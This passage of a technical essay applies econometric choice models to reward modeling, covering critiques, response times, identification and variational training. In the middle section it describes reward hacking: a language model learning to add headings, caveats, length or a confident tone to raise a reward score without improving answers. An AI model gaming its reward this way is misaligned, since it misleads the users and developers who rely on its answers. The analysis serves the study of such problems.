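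In practice, reasons are probably part cause and part justification. Suppose annotators rate how serious the error is, and the rating depends on their real perception $z$ but also rises with their preference $u$ for the accurate answer:

$$m = z + \kappa u + \eta.$$

The hybrid choice model leaves out $\kappa$. It interprets the covariance between ratings and utility as $\Gamma\sigma_\nu^2$, when it is really

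$$\operatorname{cov}(u, m) = \Gamma\sigma_\nu^2 + \kappa \operatorname{var}(u).$$

Let $z$ have a variance of 1 and $u$ a variance of 4, and suppose the analyst knows that $\eta$ has a variance of 1 and, as before, could observe $u$ directly. Among annotators of average perception, half pick the accurate answer. The last two columns give the share who would pick it if the error seemed one standard deviation more serious:

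| True effect of seriousness, $\Gamma$ | Influence of preference on the rating, $\kappa$ | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72% | 88% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 69% |

In the second row, making the error seem more serious raises the share by 22 percentage points, from 50 to 72 percent, but the analyst estimates a rise of 38 points. In the last row, the true effect is zero, and justification alone produces an estimated rise of 19 points. A second rating would not correct this if the annotator's preference also influenced it.

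### Optimization as a policy

Training a language model against a reward model resembles the campaigns that Chorus and Kroesen warn about. Those campaigns try to raise the perceived quality of buses so that more people will ride them. Training changes answers to raise a score that represents their perceived quality, and people are expected to find the new answers better. In both cases, the evidence comes from comparing options or people that already differed, and the intervention then changes one of the characteristics on which they differed.

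Suppose annotators choose friendly answers for their tone but say they chose them for being "more complete". A reward model that weights the stated reason will reward signs of completeness, such as extra headings and caveats. The language model will learn to add these, but the annotators won't like the answers any more than before. A transport campaign that made this mistake would waste its budget once, whereas reinforcement learning repeats the mistake over many rounds and favors whichever change raises the score most easily.

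The comparison is imperfect because a campaign changes only how people see the bus, while training changes the answer itself. A language model can raise its perceived accuracy by getting more dates right, as the developer wants, or by sounding more certain. If annotators did not check the dates, their ratings give no basis for scoring the two changes differently.

Researchers can use the benchmark RM-Bench to test how a reward model responds to changes in style, because it includes short and long versions of the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the English-language parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. It ranked a short correct answer above a short incorrect one in 84.6 percent of cases, but above a long incorrect one in 59.8 percent. For a model trained on the multilingual part, the share fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 percent.

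Even so, the English-trained model was more useful for training. It raised a language model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual model raised it to 69.8. The English-trained model's bias toward long answers may have done little harm in that training run. But an AI judge scores Arena Hard, and if the judge also gives long answers higher scores, the test would not detect any harm.

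### Answers can be edited and judged again

Chorus and Kroesen regard experiments with hypothetical trips as a solid basis for policies on travel time. The researcher sets the travel times, so respondents' choices cannot have influenced them, and each respondent judges several trips, so the data show how one person reacts when the time changes. Developers have the same control over AI answers. They can correct only the date in the warm answer, then randomly assign annotators to see either the original or the corrected version. The difference in how often the two groups pick the warm answer is the effect of the error, whatever reasons the annotators give.

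A developer can also change what annotators notice by pointing out the wrong date to a random half of them before they choose. In the example with identical data, this would show which of the two stories is true, because the share of that half picking the accurate answer would rise to 80 percent in one and stay at 55 percent in the other. Chorus and Kroesen propose the same test for a campaign, but here it needs no second survey months later. The annotators have also never seen these answers before, so they are close to the exception for options that do not exist yet, though they still have general tastes, such as a liking for long answers.

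Existing data provide part of such an experiment. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote feedback on single answers, and a separate group edited the answers to address it. HelpSteer3-Preference takes its prompts and answers from the same collection, so they already have feedback that nobody wrote to defend a choice between two answers. However, editors changed what the feedback criticized rather than making random changes, and they often changed several things at once, so a preference for the edited answer would not show which change mattered.

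Editing answers cannot change annotators' attitudes, such as how much they mind a factual error. A developer who hopes better instructions would make annotators care more about accuracy faces the same problem as the transport planner with a campaign. To test the instructions, the developer would have to give them to a random half of the annotators and compare the two groups' choices.

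## A joint model of comparisons and critiques, and how to check it

A developer can combine several of these remedies in one data collection plan and one statistical model. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published system.

### The specification

Each pair of answers goes to three people. One, the chooser, picks an answer. The other two, the critics, each write a critique without picking an answer or learning what the chooser picked. A language model then codes each critique as favoring answer 1, favoring answer 2 or silent, once for accuracy and once for warmth. The developer also knows how the two answers differ in length ($l$), in their score from an automatic fact-checker ($c$), and in their score from a tone classifier ($w$).

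Let $z_{\text{acc}}$ be how much more accurate answer 1 seems to annotators in general, and $z_{\text{warm}}$ how much warmer. For each attribute $a$, the structural equation is

$$z_a = A_{a,c}\,c + A_{a,w}\,w + A_{a,l}\,l + \nu_a.$$

Critic $k$ has an underlying response $m^*_{ka} = z_a + \eta_{ka}$. The critique favors answer 1 if this response is above $\tau_a$, favors answer 2 if it is below $-\tau_a$, and is otherwise silent. The choice depends on both perceptions and directly on length:

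$$u = \Gamma_{\text{acc}}\, z_{\text{acc}} + \Gamma_{\text{warm}}\, z_{\text{warm}} + B\,l + \varepsilon.$$

All the noise terms are normal. The two $\nu$ terms may be correlated. One critic's two $\eta$ terms may also be correlated, because someone who writes about tone has less room to mention the date.

This model can help separate annotators who overlook errors from annotators who don't mind them. If $A_{\text{acc},c}$ is near zero, the errors the fact-checker catches, such as the wrong tax date, hardly affect how accurate an answer seems, so annotators are probably overlooking them. If that coefficient is large but $\Gamma_{\text{acc}}$ is near zero, annotators notice the errors but don't mind them. A critic who notices an error but doesn't mention it still looks like one who missed it, so the developer would also need to ask some critics who didn't mention an error whether they noticed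 it.

Individual perceptions differ from the general one. The chooser's differences become part of $\varepsilon$, and each critic's become part of $\eta$. These differences are independent only because one person chooses and others write the critiques. If one person did both, overlooking a date would affect both the choice and the critique.

With $y = 1$ if the chooser picks answer 1 and $y = -1$ otherwise, the likelihood for one pair is

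$$L = \iint \Phi\big(y(\Gamma_{\text{acc}} z_{\text{acc}} + \Gamma_{\text{warm}} z_{\text{warm}} + B l)\big)\, P(m_1 \mid z)\, P(m_2 \mid z)\, f(z \mid x)\; dz_{\text{acc}}\, dz_{\text{warm}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two critics' codes. Suppose the curt, accurate answer seems 2 units more accurate and 2 units less warm, and is 1 unit shorter. Let both thresholds be 1, $\Gamma_{\text{acc}} = 0.7$, $\Gamma_{\text{warm}} = 0.5$ and $B = 0.2$. The chooser then picks the accurate answer with probability $\Phi(0.2)$, or 58 percent. If a critic's two errors are uncorrelated, the chance that the first critic mentions both the date and the tone is 71 percent, and the chance that the second mentions only the tone is 13 percent. The product is about 5 percent. The integral averages such products over all values of the two perceptions.

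The model needs these normalizations:

- A loading of 1 on each latent variable sets its unit and direction.
- A standard deviation of 1 for each $\eta$ sets the unit of the underlying responses.
- A standard deviation of 1 for $\varepsilon$ sets the unit of utility.
- Equations without constants, and thresholds at $\pm\tau_a$, set the origins.

The last item is partly an assumption, because it rules out a preference for whichever answer comes first. A developer can test for that preference by randomizing the order. Giving both critics the same loading and noise is also an assumption, but it is reasonable if the developer assigns critics at random.

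### What the second critic adds

The model has 15 unknowns: six coefficients $A$, two thresholds, two variances and a covariance for $\nu$, one correlation between a critic's two errors, two coefficients $\Gamma$, and $B$. With one critic, an analyst who uses only averages and correlations, as Vij and Walker do, has 14 equations. Six are the effects of the three facts on the two codes, and three are the effects of those facts on the choice. Two come from how often the critic is silent on each attribute. The last three are the correlations between the choice and each code and between the two codes.

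A second critic adds three more correlations: between the two critics' accuracy codes, between their warmth codes, and between one critic's accuracy code and the other's warmth code.

| | One critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 14 | 17 |
| Unknowns if only length affects the choice directly | 15 | 15 |
| Unknowns if all three facts may affect it directly | 17 | 17 |

The model is not identified with one critic, even if the fact-checker and tone scores are excluded from the choice equation. With two critics, it is identified without these exclusion restrictions, unless the unexplained parts of perceived accuracy and warmth are perfectly correlated. Imposing the restrictions then leaves two extra equations that can be used to test the restrictions.

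The missing correlations matter a great deal. Set warmth aside, and suppose that among pairs with the same facts, a critic's accuracy response has a correlation of 0.4 with the chooser's utility. How strongly accuracy affects choices then depends on how well two critics would agree:

| Correlation between the critics' accuracy responses | Choosers who pick an answer that seems one standard deviation more accurate, if they would otherwise split evenly |
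|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 69% |

If critics agree only weakly, each critique is a noisy measure, so a correlation of 0.4 with the choice implies a strong underlying effect. With one critic and no exclusion restrictions, all three rows fit the data. But two critics can also agree because they share an error. If the correlation between critics is 0.50 and half of it arises because both checked the deadline on the same outdated website, the model would estimate 75 percent when the right answer is 91 percent.

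The developer needs a second critic for only a random sample of pairs. If the responses were continuous, a sample of 1,000 pairs would be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.05. Three-way codes contain less information, so they would require more pairs.

### Ratings and response times

Critiques are evidence about the reasons for a choice. Response times and ratings of overall quality measure utility itself, so they can show how much better an answer is but not why.

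Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine two such measures to pick the best few of many candidates, such as job applicants or language models. Each candidate has one latent utility $\theta$, which determines both comparisons and thumbs-up ratings:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\big(\beta_1(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big), \qquad P(\text{thumbs-up for } i) = \Phi\big(\beta_0(\theta_i - \theta_0)\big).$$

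Comparisons have precision $\beta_1$ and ratings have precision $\beta_0$, so the two can differ in reliability. The unit of utility is again arbitrary, so Goldberger and Rudi fix the variance of the utilities. If the variance is 1, a comparison of two random candidates agrees with their true order 80 percent of the time when $\beta_1$ is 1, and 70 percent of the time when $\beta_1$ is 0.5.

Ratings reveal the general level of quality, which comparisons can't. Knowing that level doesn't help in picking the best candidates, but Goldberger and Rudi report that they at first mistakenly used a criterion that favored ratings for revealing it.

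Response times cost almost nothing to record. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, assume that a person's evidence drifts at random toward the better option, at an average speed equal to the reward difference $r$, until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. This gives

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

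The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a reliability of $2a$, so an annotator who waits for more evidence chooses more consistently. With $a = 1$:

| Reward difference | Chance of picking the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices barely change when the reward difference rises from 2 to 3, but the average response time falls by 31 percent. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, adding response times greatly reduces estimation error when reward differences are large. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar diffusion model to prove that response times let a reward model adapt to new types of annotators when choices alone are not enough.

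Real response times are harder to use. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their response times, even in a test on an existing dataset of AI-generated images, so their experiments show that the method works if people behave as the diffusion model of decision-making assumes. Recorded times also include reading time, which increases with the length of the answers.

People also differ in speed. Hancock, Hess and colleagues, in *An integrated choice and response time decision field theory model* (2023), developed the econometric counterpart, a hybrid choice model in which preferences build up as a person considers the options. In three datasets, people who were slower on average chose more consistently, but each person's faster decisions were usually more consistent than their slower ones. A developer who pooled everyone's times could therefore treat a careful annotator's strong preferences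 as weak ones. Hancock and colleagues also found that their model's time parameter worked much like the scale of utility in a logit, and they advise caution in interpreting it as a record of how people decide.

### An experiment with several signals

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid comparing times between people. They sort each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train a reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the gaps between the preferred and rejected answers, from the fastest comparison to the slowest, the probability of the observed order is

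$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + \dots + e^{s_n} + 1}.$$

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last, so training pushes the real gaps above zero. With only one real comparison, the formula is Bradley–Terry. The method works with any signal of how strong a preference is, because it uses only the order of the preferences by strength.

On simulated data, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals on MultiPref, which has judgments from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair. They trained each version 30 times and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference clear or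 slight raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Ranking by response time performed poorly.

The gain from agreement may simply come from information in all four votes that the baseline doesn't use. Bradley–Terry trained on vote shares would be a fairer baseline, but it is unclear how well it would do. When Fang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref, vote shares did worse than majority votes on RewardBench (71.7 against 75.9 percent) but better on PPE-P (59.3 against 57.1 percent).

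Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because MultiPref annotators also had to rate several qualities and write a justification, which obscured how long the choice itself took. A developer who wants both critiques and response times should therefore record when the annotator picks an answer and ask for the critique afterward, or collect it from someone else.

### Borrowed fixes, with their costs and limits

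| Fix | Problem it addresses | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two anchor labels per answer | Comparisons leave the origin and unit of the scores open | Judgments of single answers | Labels and comparisons must reflect the same utility |
| Second independent critique | One critique can't separate shared perceptions from a critic's own noise | Another annotator for some pairs | Critics may share errors |
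| Exclusion restriction | Too few equations | No new data | Estimates are wrong if the excluded fact affects the choice directly |
| Critique before the verdict, or from someone else | The critique may justify the choice | Slower choices, or another annotator | Writing first can change the choice, and someone else may notice different things |
| Same annotator judges twice | A split vote may reflect wavering or settled disagreement | A second judgment, days later | People may remember their answer, or miss the same error twice |
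| Random edits to answers | Correlated features get credit for each other's effects | Editing, and hundreds of judgments per effect | Edits can't change annotators' attitudes |
| Recovery of known parameters from simulated data | Software may return estimates that mean nothing | Computing time | The test assumes that the model is true |
| Comparison with the reduced form | A gain may come from extra inputs instead of critiques | Another training run | Equal predictions don't show which explanation is right |

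Fang and colleagues found that a small reward model lost little accuracy with only half of its anchor labels. But their theory implies that extra comparisons can't make up for very few anchor labels, because the smaller of the two datasets limits how precisely the model can estimate each answer's mean and standard deviation. They also used the standard deviation to choose among several answers, and picking by a low quantile of the reward instead of its mean gave better answers on average. At the 25th percentile, for example, an answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 scores −0.35, below an answer with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which scores −0.17.

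Some developers already collect judgments of single answers before the verdict. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators score each answer for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side. This order prevents them from choosing scores to fit a verdict they have already recorded, but they can still form a favorite early. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators fail to detect when researchers swap their preferences, and it also suggests having them state their criteria before they commit to a choice.

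*PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses a different order, which could also help separate overlooked errors from tolerated ones. Annotators compare two actions by an AI agent, mark whether each leaks sensitive information, state a preference and explain it. They then see an AI-written summary of the information in each action and may revise all their answers. If a developer keeps both versions, a changed preference suggests that the annotator had overlooked something. An unchanged preference is harder to interpret, since people may stick to a choice because they have already defended it. Showing the summary to a random half of annotators before they choose would avoid this problem.

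In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 percent. If people picked their usual favorite 80 percent of the time, their two judgments would match 68 percent of the time, and even a perfect reward model could predict only 80 percent of individual choices. The researchers dropped slight preferences from their tests because these were the least consistent. This makes a benchmark cleaner, but it also removes the close cases, where it is most important for a reward model to express uncertainty.

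Random edits remain the best evidence of what causes a choice, since data from unedited answers have the weakness that Chorus and Kroesen found in attitude surveys. A developer needs about 385 judgments of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a corrected date raises an answer's share from 50 to 60 percent. These judgments can be spread over many pairs if the developer only needs the average effect of correcting an error.

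The simulation test has four steps:

1. Choose values for all 15 parameters.
2. Use them to generate perceptions, choices and coded critiques for as many pairs as the real dataset contains.
3. Fit the model to the artificial data.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the estimates with the chosen values.

Passing this test shows only that the model works when its assumptions hold. The developer should also generate data that violate them, for example by letting critics share errors or the choice influence the critique, and see how far the estimates move. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on data from two different models of how people choose. Goldberger and Rudi's model treats all evaluators alike, but they also tested their method with evaluators who differed in accuracy and bias.

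For the last fix in the table, the developer trains an ordinary reward model on the choices alone, with the same inputs and the same help from other AI models. If the joint model predicts new choices clearly worse than this model does, one of the joint model's restrictions is probably false. As a second control, the developer trains the joint model on critiques shuffled between pairs. Any gain that remains after shuffling can't come from information in the critiques about their particular pairs.

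### What does not transfer

Econometricians can usually approximate the integral in the likelihood closely. This is also feasible for a reward model with two latent variables, but with ten, a grid of 20 values for each variable would need 10 trillion points per pair. Bierlaire and colleagues use simulation with 50,000 draws for 889 travelers. Using that many draws per pair for 40,000 pairs would require computing 2 billion products in each pass through the data, and training a network takes many passes.

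Variational approximation replaces the integral with an easier problem. For each pair, a second network reads the answers, the choice and the critiques, and proposes a normal distribution $q$ for the latent variables. Training then maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log L \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(y \mid z) + \log P(m_1 \mid z) + \log P(m_2 \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, f(z \mid x)\big).$$

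The first part is high when the proposed perceptions make the observed choice and critiques probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes $q$ for moving away from what the facts alone predict. The bound equals the log-likelihood only if $q$ is exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. Otherwise the bound is lower, by an amount that can vary with the parameters, so it may have a peak where the true likelihood is flat. The approximation can therefore hide an identification problem, as using too few random draws can.

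*VRM* (2026) trains a reward model this way, with one latent variable for the prompt and one for each answer. It usually estimates the average from a single random draw. Its objective includes comparisons but no ratings or critiques, so it doesn't tie any latent variable to a named quality such as accuracy or warmth.

That is the normal situation inside a neural network. Suppose one network computes two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the score $3h_1 + h_2$. Another network could compute $g_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $g_2 = h_1 - h_2$, and the score $2g_1 + g_2$, which always equals the first score. No comparison could show which features are the real ones. Setting a loading to 1 would fix the unit of $h_1$ or $g_1$ but would not give either a meaning. In the Swiss travel survey, the attitude gets its meaning from statements that the analysts chose and everyone answered.

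Coded critiques can play this part for $z_{\text{acc}}$, but coding errors change what it measures. For example, if the coder counts "more complete" as praise for accuracy, $z_{\text{acc}}$ partly measures completeness. If a network replaces the three facts in the structural equation, it may learn to predict the codes from a shortcut, such as a confident tone. To check, the developer can reword some answers to sound more confident without changing any facts, then collect new critiques. If the network's prediction of $z_{\text{acc}}$ rises but the new critics don't find the answers more accurate, the network has learned the shortcut.
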